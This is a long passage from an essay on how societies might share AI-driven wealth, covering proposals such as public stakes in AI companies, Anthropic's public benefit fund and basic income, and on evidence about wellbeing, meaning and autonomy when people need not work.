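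The bill might not survive a court challenge. IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) reports that a study by the Congressional Research Service, which gives Congress non-partisan advice, warned that companies or their shareholders could challenge the compulsory transfer as unconstitutional. One likely argument is that the government would be taking private property, for which the Fifth Amendment requires fair compensation. Supporters could reply that the transfer is a tax paid in shares.

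The fund's value would depend on whether the government had to pay for the shares. Borrowing $7 trillion to buy them at 4.82 per cent interest, the rate on ten-year loans in late November, would cost $337 billion a year. A 5 per cent payout would raise $350 billion, leaving $13 billion, or about $38 for each American.

Voluntary deals would avoid this problem. According to IANS, the federal government has invested $8.9 billion in the chipmaker Intel and holds a "golden share" in US Steel, which gives it special rights over how the company is run. In June President Trump spoke of letting the public become "a partner" in AI companies, but as of July nobody had released details of his talks with them. A company that sold the government a stake would want something in return, perhaps lighter regulation.

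Sanders's bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, and any bill that has not passed by early January 2027 lapses when the new Congress begins. Democrats will then hold majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto. Sanders was still pressing the issue in December, when he called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech covered in The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”*.

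### Betting on one industry

A fund that held only AI shares would be risky. Anthropic's shares rose by nearly half in six days at the end of November, and could fall as quickly. Past investment booms, such as the one in British railways in the 1840s, ended in crashes that hurt the wider economy. Eight technology companies associated with AI already make up more than 40 per cent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so a fall in AI shares would shrink many people's pensions as well as the fund.

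Korinek and Lockwood regard AI shares as a kind of insurance. If AI replaces a clerk, AI companies are likely to be very profitable, and a fund that holds their shares will pay her a lot. If AI disappoints, the fund will pay little, but she will probably still have her job. A more diversified fund would protect her less well against losing her job to AI.

The insurance fails if AI takes her job without making its developers rich. Competition could drive the price of AI down to the cost of running it, and the gains would then go to companies that use AI, chipmakers or landlords. Growiec and colleagues expect something like this, predicting that software's share of income will fall. In that case, a fund that held shares in all large companies, as well as land and data centres, would protect her better. Averaging payments over several years, as the Sanders bill would, protects people only against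 a brief crash.

Nobody knows exactly what a private AI company is worth, which makes an annual tax on its value hard to administer. A tax payable in shares avoids this problem because half the shares represent half the company, whatever its value. Valuation is still difficult for a company like Google, which uses AI in its search engine, advertising and phones. Someone would have to decide which parts of the company counted as its AI business, and Google would have a strong incentive to make that part look small.

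### An account in the clerk's name

The government could also give the clerk shares of her own, instead of owning them on her behalf. The United States already does this for children, though the clerk is too old to qualify. Under a 2025 law, the Treasury deposits $1,000 for each citizen born from 2025 to 2028, in an account that the child cannot normally draw on before turning 18. Over 18 years, $1,000 would grow to about $3,400 at 7 per cent a year, or about $12,400 at 15 per cent. The larger sum would then pay about $620 a year at the 5 per cent rate.

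These accounts can hold only index funds, which spread money across many listed companies. Anthropic wants to make more people eligible and let the accounts hold direct stakes in AI companies. It proposed this in an economic framework it published alongside Amodei's essay on AI policy in June 2026.

The framework has a different plan for each of three levels of unemployment. At about 5 per cent, Anthropic suggests broader capital accounts, training grants and insurance for people who have to take a lower-paid job. At 10 per cent, its priority is larger unemployment benefits, and it would also consider encouraging companies to replace workers more gradually. If unemployment rose beyond anything the country has known, the government would need new taxes and new ways to share the revenue, such as a basic income, a public fund or the distribution of company shares. Anthropic says it is least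 sure about this last case, which matters most to people who hope never to need a job.

Unemployment is also an imperfect trigger. The clerk might keep her job while her pay fell by half, or give up looking for work and drop out of the official unemployment figures. Anthropic says governments should watch wages and the labour share too. If workers lose political influence as their labour becomes less valuable, waiting for a crisis would leave them asking for new rights when they are least able to insist on them, whereas deposits made early would already belong to them.

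An account gives its owner more independence than a public fund does. The government would have to take her property to stop her income, and courts usually protect property better than benefits. But she could also sell the property and lose the income. Between 1992 and 1994 the Russian government gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people who needed cash sold theirs cheaply, and a few buyers came to own much of the country's industry.

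Growiec and colleagues therefore argue that people should not be able to sell their basic capital or accumulate other people's. This would keep ownership equal, but the clerk could not sell her share to pay for an operation or start a business. She would have something close to a basic income that rises with profits, and perhaps a vote.

### What companies have promised

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, then at Oxford, proposed in *The Windfall Clause* that AI companies sign a contract to give away part of any enormous future profits. A company is more likely to agree while such profits seem remote, because the promise costs it little and earns it goodwill. The contract would still bind the company if the profits arrived.

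In one illustrative schedule, the share of profits a company would give away depends on how large those profits are relative to world output. The company would give nothing from profits below 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent of those between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of anything above that. World output is about $120 trillion a year, so a company that earned 2 per cent of it, or $2.4 trillion, would owe about $251 billion. Divided among everyone on Earth, that would be about $30 each.

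The sum is small because the rates stay low until a company dominates the world economy. Enforcement is also doubtful, since a company with trillions in profits could afford to fight in court for decades or move profits to a subsidiary that never signed. Still, a contract would give somebody the right to sue.

Anthropic made a larger and more immediate promise in October 2026. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5 per cent of the company's shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by 50 per cent above a baseline. The fund might give to charities or pay money directly to "specific populations", including workers who lose out to AI. The fund's shares may not finance lobbying or political donations.

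The fund has since received nearly 850 million shares, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch. At about $95 each, they were worth some $80 billion. A 5 per cent annual payout would be $4 billion, or $12 for each American. The same $4 billion could instead pay $15,000 a year to about 267,000 people.

The fund's growth depends on how the company defines the 50 per cent steps, and the board could decide to add nothing. Suppose Anthropic's shares rose tenfold from their offering price of $83. If each step is half of the original value, the shares would pass 18 steps, and the fund could own 41 per cent of the company. If each step is 50 per cent above the last, they would pass only five, and the fund could own 15 per cent. At a 5 per cent payout, the first definition would give each American about $850 a year and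 the second about $310.

Nobody outside Anthropic would control these decisions, because the fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. In October Anthropic had not yet announced how it would govern the fund, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic elects most of its directors, according to the company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The founders' company holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. The trustees might be more generous than ordinary shareholders, but the clerk can't vote for them or remove them.

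She would be in much the same position as someone living on a payment that a kind company could withdraw. Anthropic could give up some of its control by passing the shares to an independent body that has published rules and includes representatives of the recipients.

Musk advised Anthropic to give the shares directly to the public. Each American would get about two and a half shares, worth roughly $240 at $95 a share. Recipients would own them outright and owe Anthropic nothing. But most people would have little reason to keep such a small holding, and those who sold would not share in the company's later growth.

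### Owners who can leave

A country that taxes capital heavily may drive it away. Companies can register their patents in a low-tax country, and investors can build their next data centre elsewhere. Growiec and colleagues consider this one of the main practical obstacles to capital taxes and think international agreements may be necessary.

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15 per cent tax on their profits wherever they earned them. In January 2026, after American pressure, they agreed to exempt companies based in the United States from the main rules. These agreements show that countries can co-operate on tax, but also that the country with most of the leading AI companies can get its own companies exempted.

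A single country can make it harder for companies to avoid payments by moving abroad. It could base a company's payments on its sales inside the country, as the economist Mark Garman has suggested for a basic capital fund. An AI company that moved its headquarters to Bermuda would then still owe money on its sales to American customers. Data centres are also harder to move than patents, because they need large supplies of power and take years to build. A one-time transfer of shares gives a company less reason to leave than an annual tax, since the company can't escape it by moving afterwards. But investors may fear a second transfer and invest less.

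### Countries without AI companies

Most countries have no leading AI company to tax. If employers there replaced workers with American or Chinese AI, some of the money once paid in local wages would go to foreign owners. Residents would be poorer, but Growiec and colleagues point out that inequality among them could fall, because the people getting rich would live elsewhere. The model treats income that goes to foreign owners just like income that AI systems keep for themselves, since local people cannot spend either.

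A country that buys AI from abroad could tax what its people and companies spend on it. Suppose output is $2,000 per person and 5 per cent of it is spent on foreign AI. A 10 per cent tax would raise $10 per person. If AI replaced most workers and spending on it reached half of output, a 20 per cent tax would raise $200 per person. That would matter to a poor family, but it would not replace a wage. The AI company might also pass the tax on by raising its prices.

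Powerful countries may not allow even this. Canada planned to tax the revenue of large technology companies, most of them American, but dropped the tax in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Poorer countries have less to bargain with, although many of them acting together might be able to keep such a tax.

A country could instead buy shares in foreign AI companies. Norway has no leading AI company, but its oil fund owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares, including stakes in the large American technology companies. If those companies' profits soared, Norwegians would share in them. Ethiopia can't do the same because it has no oil money to invest. Rich countries or AI companies could give shares to a fund for poor countries, so those countries would own an asset and not have to ask for aid every year.

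The most ambitious proposals would pay everyone on Earth. O'Keefe and his co-authors wanted windfall profits to benefit humanity broadly, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari has argued that full automation would require a global basic income. Tenfold economic growth would make such payments affordable, since doubling today's incomes in sub-Saharan Africa would then take only about 1 per cent of American output.

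The United States spent only about 0.2 per cent of its national income on foreign aid in 2024, and it closed its main aid agency the following year. In 1970 the United Nations asked rich countries to give 0.7 per cent, but only a handful have ever done so. Rich countries have grown much richer since then, but most have not increased the share of their income that they give.

People in poor countries also can't vote in American elections. The clerk can at least threaten to vote against a president who cuts her dividend, while a woman who has lost her job in a Bangladeshi clothing factory would depend on foreign voters or the directors of a foreign company. A treaty could give her government a legal claim to part of the profits. But the United States could withdraw from it, and her government might not pass the money on.

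## Whether people live well when they need not work

A billing clerk with a secure income large enough to live on could leave her job, but she might not be happier without it. People who receive money they did not work for usually feel about the same or better, whereas people who lose their jobs usually feel much worse. The difference may come from the income, from the other things a job provides, or from whether people chose to stop working.

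### Money without work

Economists have compared several groups who received extra money with similar people who did not.

| Place | Who received the money | Payment | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas and Illinois, 2020–23 | 1,000 people aged 21 to 40 on low incomes | $1,000 a month for three years | 2,000 people who received $50 a month |
| Germany, 2021–24 | 107 people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone on below-average incomes | €1,200 a month for three years | 1,580 people who received small fees for answering surveys |
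| Finland, 2017–18 | 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58 | €560 a month for two years | Other unemployed people on the same benefit |
| Alaska, since 1982 | Nearly every resident | Usually $1,000 to $2,000 a year | A weighted mix of other states |
| Sweden | Lottery winners | One-off prizes, some above $100,000 | Players who won less or nothing |

The American trial, run by the research group OpenResearch and partly funded by Sam Altman, raised household incomes by about 40 per cent. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, and that their partners cut back by about as much. Recipients' labour market participation fell by about 4 percentage points. For every dollar a household received, it earned about 29 cents less. People who worked less mainly took more leisure,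 and did not spend noticeably more time on childcare, exercise or looking for a job.

On the whole, recipients did not move into the more pleasant jobs that Van Parijs hopes for. Vivalt and colleagues asked detailed questions about working conditions and found no improvement, although three years of payments may be too short a time for someone to risk changing careers. Recipients also felt better only in the first year. Miller, Rhodes and colleagues found in *Does Income Affect Health?* (2024) that stress and food security improved a lot, but only briefly. Miller's *New Research* reports some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important.

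These results look disappointing if the aim is to make people happier or move them into better jobs. They look better by the standard of real freedom, because recipients could choose between more spending and more free time, and many chose some of both.

Many smaller American trials have reported that recipients worked slightly more. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, examines 30 trials that chose recipients at random and published employment results. On average, the share of people with jobs rose by 0.8 percentage points. *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), from the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for such payments, concludes that cash strengthens employment. But only four of the 30 trials paid at least 500 people, and chance can easily distort the results of small trials. With 100 people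 in each group, about 60 per cent of whom have jobs, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 7 percentage points about a third of the time.

In Finland, recipients kept their €560 if they found a job, so they had more reason to take one than other unemployed people. But they worked no more days than the others in the first year. In the second year they worked about six days more, but the government had tightened the rules for other unemployed people, so the extra days may not be due to the payments. Recipients rated their lives at 7.3 out of 10, and the comparison group rated theirs at 6.8. Only 31 per cent of recipients and 20 per cent of the others answered the survey, though, and those who did may have been unusually content.

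The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that Alaska's dividend did not change the share of people with jobs, but raised the share in part-time work by about 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that some residents cut their hours, while shops hired more people because customers had extra money to spend. Paying everyone can increase hiring in this way, but a trial that pays a few people scattered across a state would miss that effect. Alaska's dividend is too small to live on, so the study provides little evidence about who would quit if they could afford to.

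People work less when they have more money, but most go on working. Some of the evidence comes from lottery prizes, which can be large enough to live on. Guido Imbens and colleagues found that winners in Massachusetts, who were paid in yearly instalments, earned about 11 cents less for each dollar they received. Mikhail Golosov and colleagues, using American tax records, put the reduction at about 50 cents. The figure for individual recipients in the OpenResearch trial, 16 cents, lies between the two. In Sweden, David Cesarini and colleagues found that a $100,000 prize reduced a winner's earnings by only about $1,100 a year.

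### Why German recipients felt better

The German payment had even less effect on work. *Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found no change in the share of people with jobs. A small shift towards part-time work, which could have been due to chance, cost the government about €90 a month per recipient in lost taxes and contributions. According to WU Vienna, a university involved in the study, both the public and academic experts had expected people to reduce their work much more.

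Recipients also felt much better, and the improvement lasted, unlike the Americans'. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) reports the change in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. Mental health improved by 0.31 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to above about 62 per cent of it. Overall life satisfaction rose by 0.43, and recipients felt more in control of their lives.

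Eighteen months after the last payment, the improvement was about as large as during the trial. Recipients were no longer more satisfied with their incomes, so the lasting improvement must have come from something else. During the trial they had saved more than a third of the money, spent 1.3 hours more a week with friends, and given 7 to 8 per cent of the payment to charities, friends and family. Bohmann and colleagues think these changes may have kept recipients happier.

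The evidence is weaker for purpose in life, the measure most relevant to the fear that people would feel useless without work. Purpose rose by 0.25 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, but more than half of that gap came from a fall among people who did not get the money. All these measures are also self-reported. The researchers had planned to check them against a stress hormone measured in hair, but too few participants supplied samples.

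The results may differ from the American trial partly because Germans who lived alone could decide for themselves how to use the money. The average American household had three members, so $1,000 was worth less to each of them and the recipient may have had to negotiate over it. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving the same payment to households of different sizes. The Germans also had better public health insurance and unemployment benefits, so they had less need to spend the money on emergencies. About 94 per cent of the Germans already had paid work, compared with 58 per cent of the Americans.

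Receiving the money monthly may also help. Lottery studies have produced mixed results on whether winning makes people happier. In one Swedish study that Bohmann and colleagues discuss, each $100,000 of winnings raised long-term life satisfaction by only 0.034 standard deviations and did not improve mental health. The German payments totaled €43,200, yet their effect on general life satisfaction was about ten times as large. A monthly income is easier to plan around than a windfall, although part of the gap may be due to the Swedes answering many years after they won.

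### What unemployed people lose

In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose flax mill had closed. By 1932 three quarters of its families had nobody in work. Daniel Susskind's *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023) recounts that the villagers had unlimited free time but left political parties, stopped going to cultural events and borrowed fewer library books. Men walked more slowly in the street and stopped more often.

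Poverty must explain part of this, since many families could barely feed themselves. But later researchers compared people with similar incomes and still found that those without jobs were much less satisfied with life. Unhappy people might also be more likely to lose their jobs. To allow for this, Sonja Kassenboehmer and John Haisken-DeNew looked at German workers whose companies had closed, and found that losing a job still made people less satisfied.

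Lost status seems to be an important part of the harm of unemployment. In *Changing identity* (2014), Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that unemployed Germans became considerably more satisfied when they retired. Their days changed little, but they could now call themselves pensioners. Andrew Clark found that unemployed people in Britain suffered less when many people around them were unemployed too. If nearly everyone stopped working, people without jobs would have no reason to be ashamed of it.

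Jahoda thought that a job also gives people a timetable, regular company, activity and a shared purpose. In Marienthal, women who had lost their factory jobs still had households to run, and they seemed less adrift than the men. However, Knabe and colleagues found in a later German study that unemployed people enjoyed an average day about as much as employed people did, even though they were less satisfied with their lives as a whole. A structured day may therefore matter less than Jahoda believed, at least where benefits keep people out of poverty.

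People in the cash trials could also choose how much to work, which the mill workers could not. Retirement is a useful comparison because many people look forward to it. Stevenson's *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World* cites research in which lower-income workers gained a greater sense of purpose when they retired. Someone who spends the day sending bills for a manager who mocks her could be relieved to lose the job if she kept the income.

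From 2020 to 2024, a public programme in Marienthal tried to give people these benefits back by offering a job to anyone who had been out of work for nine months. Nearly everyone accepted. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner, who evaluated the programme, report in Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) that participants' incomes rose by only €153 a month, but that they had much more structure in their days, more company, and a stronger sense that others recognised what they did. Because the job provided all these things at once, it is unclear from the programme which one helped most.

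The results of the Marienthal job guarantee weaken the case for forcing people to work for their own good. A person who would benefit from a job can accept an offer, so threatening to stop her benefits helps only if she is too discouraged to see that the job would help her. People in Marienthal had good reason to be discouraged after long unemployment, yet they took the jobs. Those who had been unemployed for less than nine months also found work faster than similar people elsewhere, so they were not just waiting for the guarantee.

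### What would change if nobody worked

A three-year payment might lead people to cut their hours less than a permanent one would. A recipient in the OpenResearch trial who spread her $36,000 over the remaining 35 years of her working life would have had only about $1,000 a year to spend, too little to justify leaving a job. But Vivalt and colleagues found that recipients used nearly all the money as it arrived. They may therefore have behaved much as they would have with a permanent income, except that quitting would have left them with a gap in their careers when the payments ended.

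Recipients also lived among people who still worked. If only the clerk stopped working, her friends would still be in the office on a Tuesday afternoon. If everyone stopped, her friends would be free to see her, but none of them would meet new people at work. Having free time at the same time does not guarantee company either. Most of Marienthal was free at once, and people stopped going to its clubs. But the villagers were poor and wanted the mill to reopen, and people with a comfortable income for life would have less reason to want their workplaces back.

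Aristocrats lived comfortably without jobs for centuries. Susskind points out that Aristotle thought working as a craftsman or trader was beneath a citizen, so people have not always respected work as much as they do now. But aristocrats often drew their status from being above those who had to work, and nobody could take pride in that if machines did all the work.

American housewives of the 1950s are a closer comparison in some ways. Many lived comfortably on a husband's wage and had machines for the heaviest chores, and few people thought less of them for having no job. Yet in 1963 the writer Betty Friedan called their widespread unhappiness "the problem that has no name". Stevenson thinks appliances had removed much of the need for their work before society offered them anything else to do. But these women depended on their husbands and faced discrimination if they looked for jobs, so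 their unhappiness may have come as much from a lack of freedom as from a lack of work.

### Income and meaning

Susskind separates two problems that a society without enough work would face. People would need a source of income other than wages, and some would need a new source of meaning. A basic income solves only the income problem. He thinks people who prefer a job guarantee usually assume, often without saying so, that nothing else can replace the meaning people find in work.

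He doubts this assumption. In a survey of 17 rich countries, only a quarter of adults mentioned their occupation when researchers asked what made their lives meaningful. In Britain, almost 40 per cent of people think their job makes no meaningful contribution to the world. Work gives some people a purpose, but that does not mean they could not find one elsewhere. Many people already find it in raising children, volunteering or hobbies. Surveys of people who have organised their lives around work also cannot show what their grandchildren would find meaningful without it.

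Stevenson's evidence suggests that money would not be enough. Across countries, each doubling of income goes with roughly the same rise in life satisfaction, so an increase from $75,000 to $150,000 adds about as much as one from $10,000 to $20,000. By that measure, tenfold growth would make people much more satisfied with their lives if they shared it. But in a survey of 132 countries, people in poor countries were more likely than people in rich ones to say that their lives had an important purpose or meaning. The difference disappeared once researchers controlled for religion.

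In Japan, richer people report slightly more *ikigai* (roughly, what makes life worth living). Volunteering and taking part in the community are much more strongly associated with it, perhaps partly because people who already have a purpose are more likely to volunteer. Still, this suggests that the clerk's sense of purpose would depend less on her income than on what she did with her time and with whom.

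Susskind thinks this would create a problem for governments. Many liberal philosophers hold that the state should not favour one idea of a good life over others. A government that guaranteed jobs would favour work, while one that paid everyone to stay at home would favour leisure. Kasy and Lehner recommend combining a basic income for everyone with guaranteed jobs for those who want them, which would leave the choice to the clerk. Officials would still have to decide which jobs to create and how much to pay for them, so they could not be entirely neutral.

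### When machines do everything better

Even in a society that no longer needed paid work, people would still have to exercise to stay fit, practise to learn the piano and take trouble to bring up a child well. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what would happen if even this effort became unnecessary.

He arrives at this world in steps. In a post-scarcity society, people have plenty of everything they need. In a post-work society, machines also do all the jobs. In the post-instrumental condition, nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. A machine could keep the clerk fit while she slept, or put the ability to play the piano straight into her brain. At that point people could also redesign their own bodies and minds.

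Hammerton's review *Deep Utopia* (2024) explains Bostrom's distinction between shallow and deep redundancy. Shallow redundancy means that nobody needs people's paid work. Bostrom thinks a society could handle this by developing a culture of leisure, in which schools taught children to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation instead of preparing them for jobs. Deep redundancy means that people's efforts outside work are pointless too. For example, someone who gardens for the vegetables could get better ones without gardening, so hobbies are a less obvious answer to deep redundancy.

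Bostrom responds with several reasons why such a life could still be good. The simplest is pleasure, since people could feel intense happiness whenever they liked. For those who find pleasure alone empty, he adds the texture of experience, meaning that people could be aware of something beautiful or true while feeling good. They could, for example, understand a great novel or a mathematical proof more deeply than anyone can today.

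People could also do things because they enjoy doing them. A person who enjoys walking in the woods loses nothing when someone invents a faster way to cross them. Someone who wants a challenge could adopt an artificial purpose, a goal set in order to have something to strive for. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* gives the example of climbing Everest. Climbers want to get there on foot even though they could already hire a helicopter.

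The last layer is purposes that come from ties to other people. A player may matter to a team and its supporters, and only a woman's own descendants can fulfil her wish that they remember her. Unlike with invented purposes, a person cannot drop these without letting somebody down. Religious rituals may be similar, since a robot cannot fast on someone's behalf.

### Raising a child

Suppose the clerk has a daughter, and a machine could raise the girl better by almost any measure. It never loses its temper, detects every illness early and could teach her to read at four, two years earlier than her mother would. If being a good mother only meant producing a healthy and capable adult, the clerk should let the machine raise her.

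Bostrom's earlier layers include other things the clerk could have. She could feel the joy of holding a newborn without having a baby, or watch her daughter with complete attention while the machine did the work. She could play with the girl because they both enjoyed it. She could also teach her daughter to read without help as a challenge to herself, though her daughter might object to being taught for that reason.

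A better reason is the bond between the girl and her mother. When the girl looks into the audience at a school play, she wants her mother to be there, rather than the best possible spectator. The machine cannot meet this need by performing better.

Abundance also makes it less harmful for the clerk to do things badly. Today a child who learns to read late may do worse at school and earn less. If nobody needed to earn a living, learning to read as late as six would do the girl little harm, and the two of them could enjoy the lessons. A high fever could still do her serious harm, so the clerk should let the machine treat it. The clerk would then have fewer duties than parents have now, but the remaining ones would be those where it mattered that she did them herself.

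This reasoning depends on people still wanting one another. If parents could redesign their children's minds, a busy mother could make her daughter equally happy with any adult. Bostrom's most advanced utopia would allow such changes, so ties between particular people would survive there only if people chose not to change them.

### A life of games

The Irish philosopher John Danaher is more willing than Bostrom to recommend one way of life. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that most paid work is bad for people and that they should welcome its end. But he worries that automation could take away people's achievements, since scientists who watch an AI find the cure for a disease have achieved very little themselves.

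He considers merging people with machines so that they can keep up, but he prefers what he calls a virtual utopia, in which people devote themselves to games in a very broad sense. He draws on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could put the ball in the hole by hand, but the rules forbid it, and she accepts them because they make the game possible. A robot that plays better does not spoil her game, just as cars do not spoil running races.

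Danaher thinks games would let people develop skill, courage and friendship, which are real even when the obstacles are unnecessary. One objection is that a life of games would be trivial. Thomas Hurka, another philosopher, thinks overcoming a difficulty is valuable in itself, but more valuable when it also does some good, as when a doctor finds a cure. On his view, people in Danaher's utopia would have real achievements, but not the best kind. Suits himself imagined that people might come to think their lives worthless if they learned they had only been playing.

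Danaher can reply that nobody should want diseases to continue so that doctors can have better achievements. That seems right, but it shows only that ending diseases would be worth the loss of such achievements.

Astral Codex Ten doubts that sport would stay interesting. If scientists could predict from a weightlifter's genes and training exactly how much she would lift, there would be little reason to hold a contest. Hiding the prediction from players and spectators may solve this, much as people avoid hearing the result of a match they plan to watch later. A harder problem is that people who could redesign their bodies would have to agree on what counted as cheating.

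The blog is more favorable to Bostrom's brief suggestion that people could set aside places where the machines would not rescue anyone. The danger there would be real, since a climber who fell would die. But somebody would have to decide whether the machines should rescue someone who changed her mind once she was in danger.

### Whether people need to be needed

Some philosophers think a good life requires contributing something that other people need. Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog list social contribution among the goods that people get from work besides money. Thaddeus Metz holds that part of a meaningful life is pursuing what is good in a way that actually produces value. If machines would produce the same value anyway, people in deep utopia could not meet this condition, no matter how hard they played or how happy they felt.

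Bostrom accepts that this follows from Metz's theory, but asks why it would not be enough to love and appreciate what is good. On his own account, a person's life can have meaning if she devotes it to a purpose larger than herself, even if she does not bring about any good. Hammerton finds this plausible but complains that Bostrom does not defend it against rival theories. Bostrom also does not explain how much pleasure or beauty would make up for a loss of meaning.

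This gap matters because the weight given to meaning can determine which life is better. Suppose a life today scores 6 out of 10 for meaning and 5 for everything else, while a life in deep utopia scores 2 and 9. If the two scores count equally, both lives average 5.5. A person should therefore prefer life today if they give meaning more than half the weight, and utopia if they give it less.

Bostrom might reply that the scale is too short, because the pleasures of utopia could be far greater than anything people now know. That would not persuade someone who thinks no amount of pleasure can make up for a pointless life. As Hammerton suggests, Bostrom could also say that he did not set out to settle the technical questions of value theory. He wanted to use an extreme case to find out what people care about and make them think about it before they have to choose.

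A simpler reply is that machines could not meet every need. A machine could keep the clerk's father company, but he may want his daughter's company, which only she can give. By visiting him, she would produce value in Metz's sense. Deep redundancy would then be less complete than it sounds, as long as people still cared who did things for them.

Some political work would also remain if people wanted to stay free. Even if an AI could run a country better than voters or their representatives, citizens who left every decision to it would be living under Pettit's kind master. To avoid that, they would have to keep learning about public questions, arguing and voting. Bostrom could answer that people might one day build institutions so reliable that nobody had to watch them, but somebody would still have to be able to check that they were still reliable.

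Relying on ties to others has two drawbacks. First, the clerk's father could say she must never move away because he needs her, and she might then feel less free than she did at work. Second, some people have too few ties. Stevenson cites a finding that about a quarter of Americans have nobody to give them social or emotional support. Many of them now see colleagues during the week, but if nobody needed them at work, they would be alone despite a secure income.

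## Whether AI would loosen social constraints or tighten them

AI could weaken people's control over one another by giving everyone an income of their own, making expert help cheap, and letting people who are ill or disabled do more for themselves. If the billing clerk's father says she must never move away, a larger income will not change his mind, but it could help her leave anyway. AI could also strengthen that control, because AI systems can monitor, judge and persuade people.

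### Money and power in the household

A wife with her own income can leave a violent husband, and a husband who knows that may treat her better even if she stays. The economists Johannes Haushofer and Jeremy Shapiro tested part of this idea in rural Kenya in 2011 and 2012. The charity GiveDirectly gave 503 poor households either $404 or $1,525, and the researchers chose at random whether the husband or the wife received the money. According to *Improving Economic and Psychological Well-being through Unconditional Cash Transfer in Kenya*, a summary of the trial by the research network J-PAL, the households spent 23 per cent more each month and felt better. But women did not gain significantly more power on the trial's measures, which included domestic violence and a say in decisions. Wang, Qiu and Luo (2019) reanalysed the data in *Impact of unconditional cash transfers* and also found no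 overall effect on women's empowerment.

Violence did fall when researchers looked at it separately. *Income Changes and Intimate Partner Violence*, a later paper on the same trial, found that payments to women reduced physical violence by 0.26 standard deviations and sexual violence by 0.22. Payments to men also reduced physical violence, by 0.18, so the wife's stronger bargaining position cannot be the whole explanation. Couples may have had less to fight about. *Assessing the durability of a cash transfer on physical intimate partner violence* (Groves, Gebrekristos and colleagues, 2024) found that young women in South Africa who received cash were less likely to suffer violence from a partner, partly because they had fewer sexual relationships, which is closer to the freedom to say no.

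Relatives can also take control of the money. *There is no point giving cash to women...* (Gram, Skordis-Worrall and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with women in rural Nepal and their mothers-in-law about cash meant to improve newborn health. *Women's participation in household decision-making* cites a programme in Egypt that reduced the control that women without formal education had over decisions. In Papua New Guinea, Smith found that the share of women reporting emotional violence was 20.2 percentage points higher among those who earned more cash than their partners. Some men may punish a wife for out-earning them, though women with abusive partners may also have more reason to earn.

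None of these women received enough to live alone for good. American experiments in the 1970s came closer by guaranteeing families in Seattle and Denver an income for several years, whether or not the couple stayed together. The first analysts reported that many more couples separated, but in 1990 Glen Cain and Douglas Wissoker reanalysed the data and found no such effect. So nobody knows whether a secure income would lead many people to leave their partners, though it would let those who wanted to leave afford the rent.

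An income from the government can also tie people to a place. Alaska pays its dividend only to people who have lived there for a full calendar year and intend to stay. A country that paid its citizens generously might restrict immigration more tightly, because each new citizen would be entitled to a share. A woman born in Bangladesh might then find it harder to move to the United States than she does now.

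### Expert help without the expert

A doctor has both the knowledge to diagnose a patient and the legal power to prescribe medicine. AI could supply the knowledge cheaply, but the law would have to change before it could prescribe. Utah began a pilot in January 2026 that lets an AI system renew some prescriptions.

The best evidence that AI can spread knowledge comes from education. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial by Google and the education company Eedi with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Pupils who chatted with an AI tutor later solved 66.2 per cent of new problems on the next topics, compared with 60.7 per cent for pupils who had only human tutors. But human tutors checked every message the AI drafted, so the trial did not test how the AI would perform unsupervised.

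In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Some were allowed to use an ordinary chatbot. In tests without AI, these students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others the same day and 3.9 points higher a week later. Most users asked the chatbot to explain things. The 9 per cent who mainly had it write for them handed in better essays on the day, but their unaided essays a week later were no better than those of students who had never had access. Students chose how to use the chatbot, so part of this difference may reflect differences between those who delegated the writing and those who didn't.

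Less confident students have the most to gain from a patient tutor, but they may also rely on it too much. Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI alone may not be enough*, gave students of mathematical proof a chatbot and a tool that commented on their attempts at proofs. Their homework improved. Less confident students used the chatbot more, which contributed to lower midterm marks, but they also used the commenting tool more, which contributed to higher final exam marks.

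Few trials of AI tutors have lasted long or taken place in ordinary schools. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026) found very few extensive evaluations, although in one trial an AI tutor improved performance in a Harvard physics course. In September, *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) called the evidence for school science "comparatively sparse".

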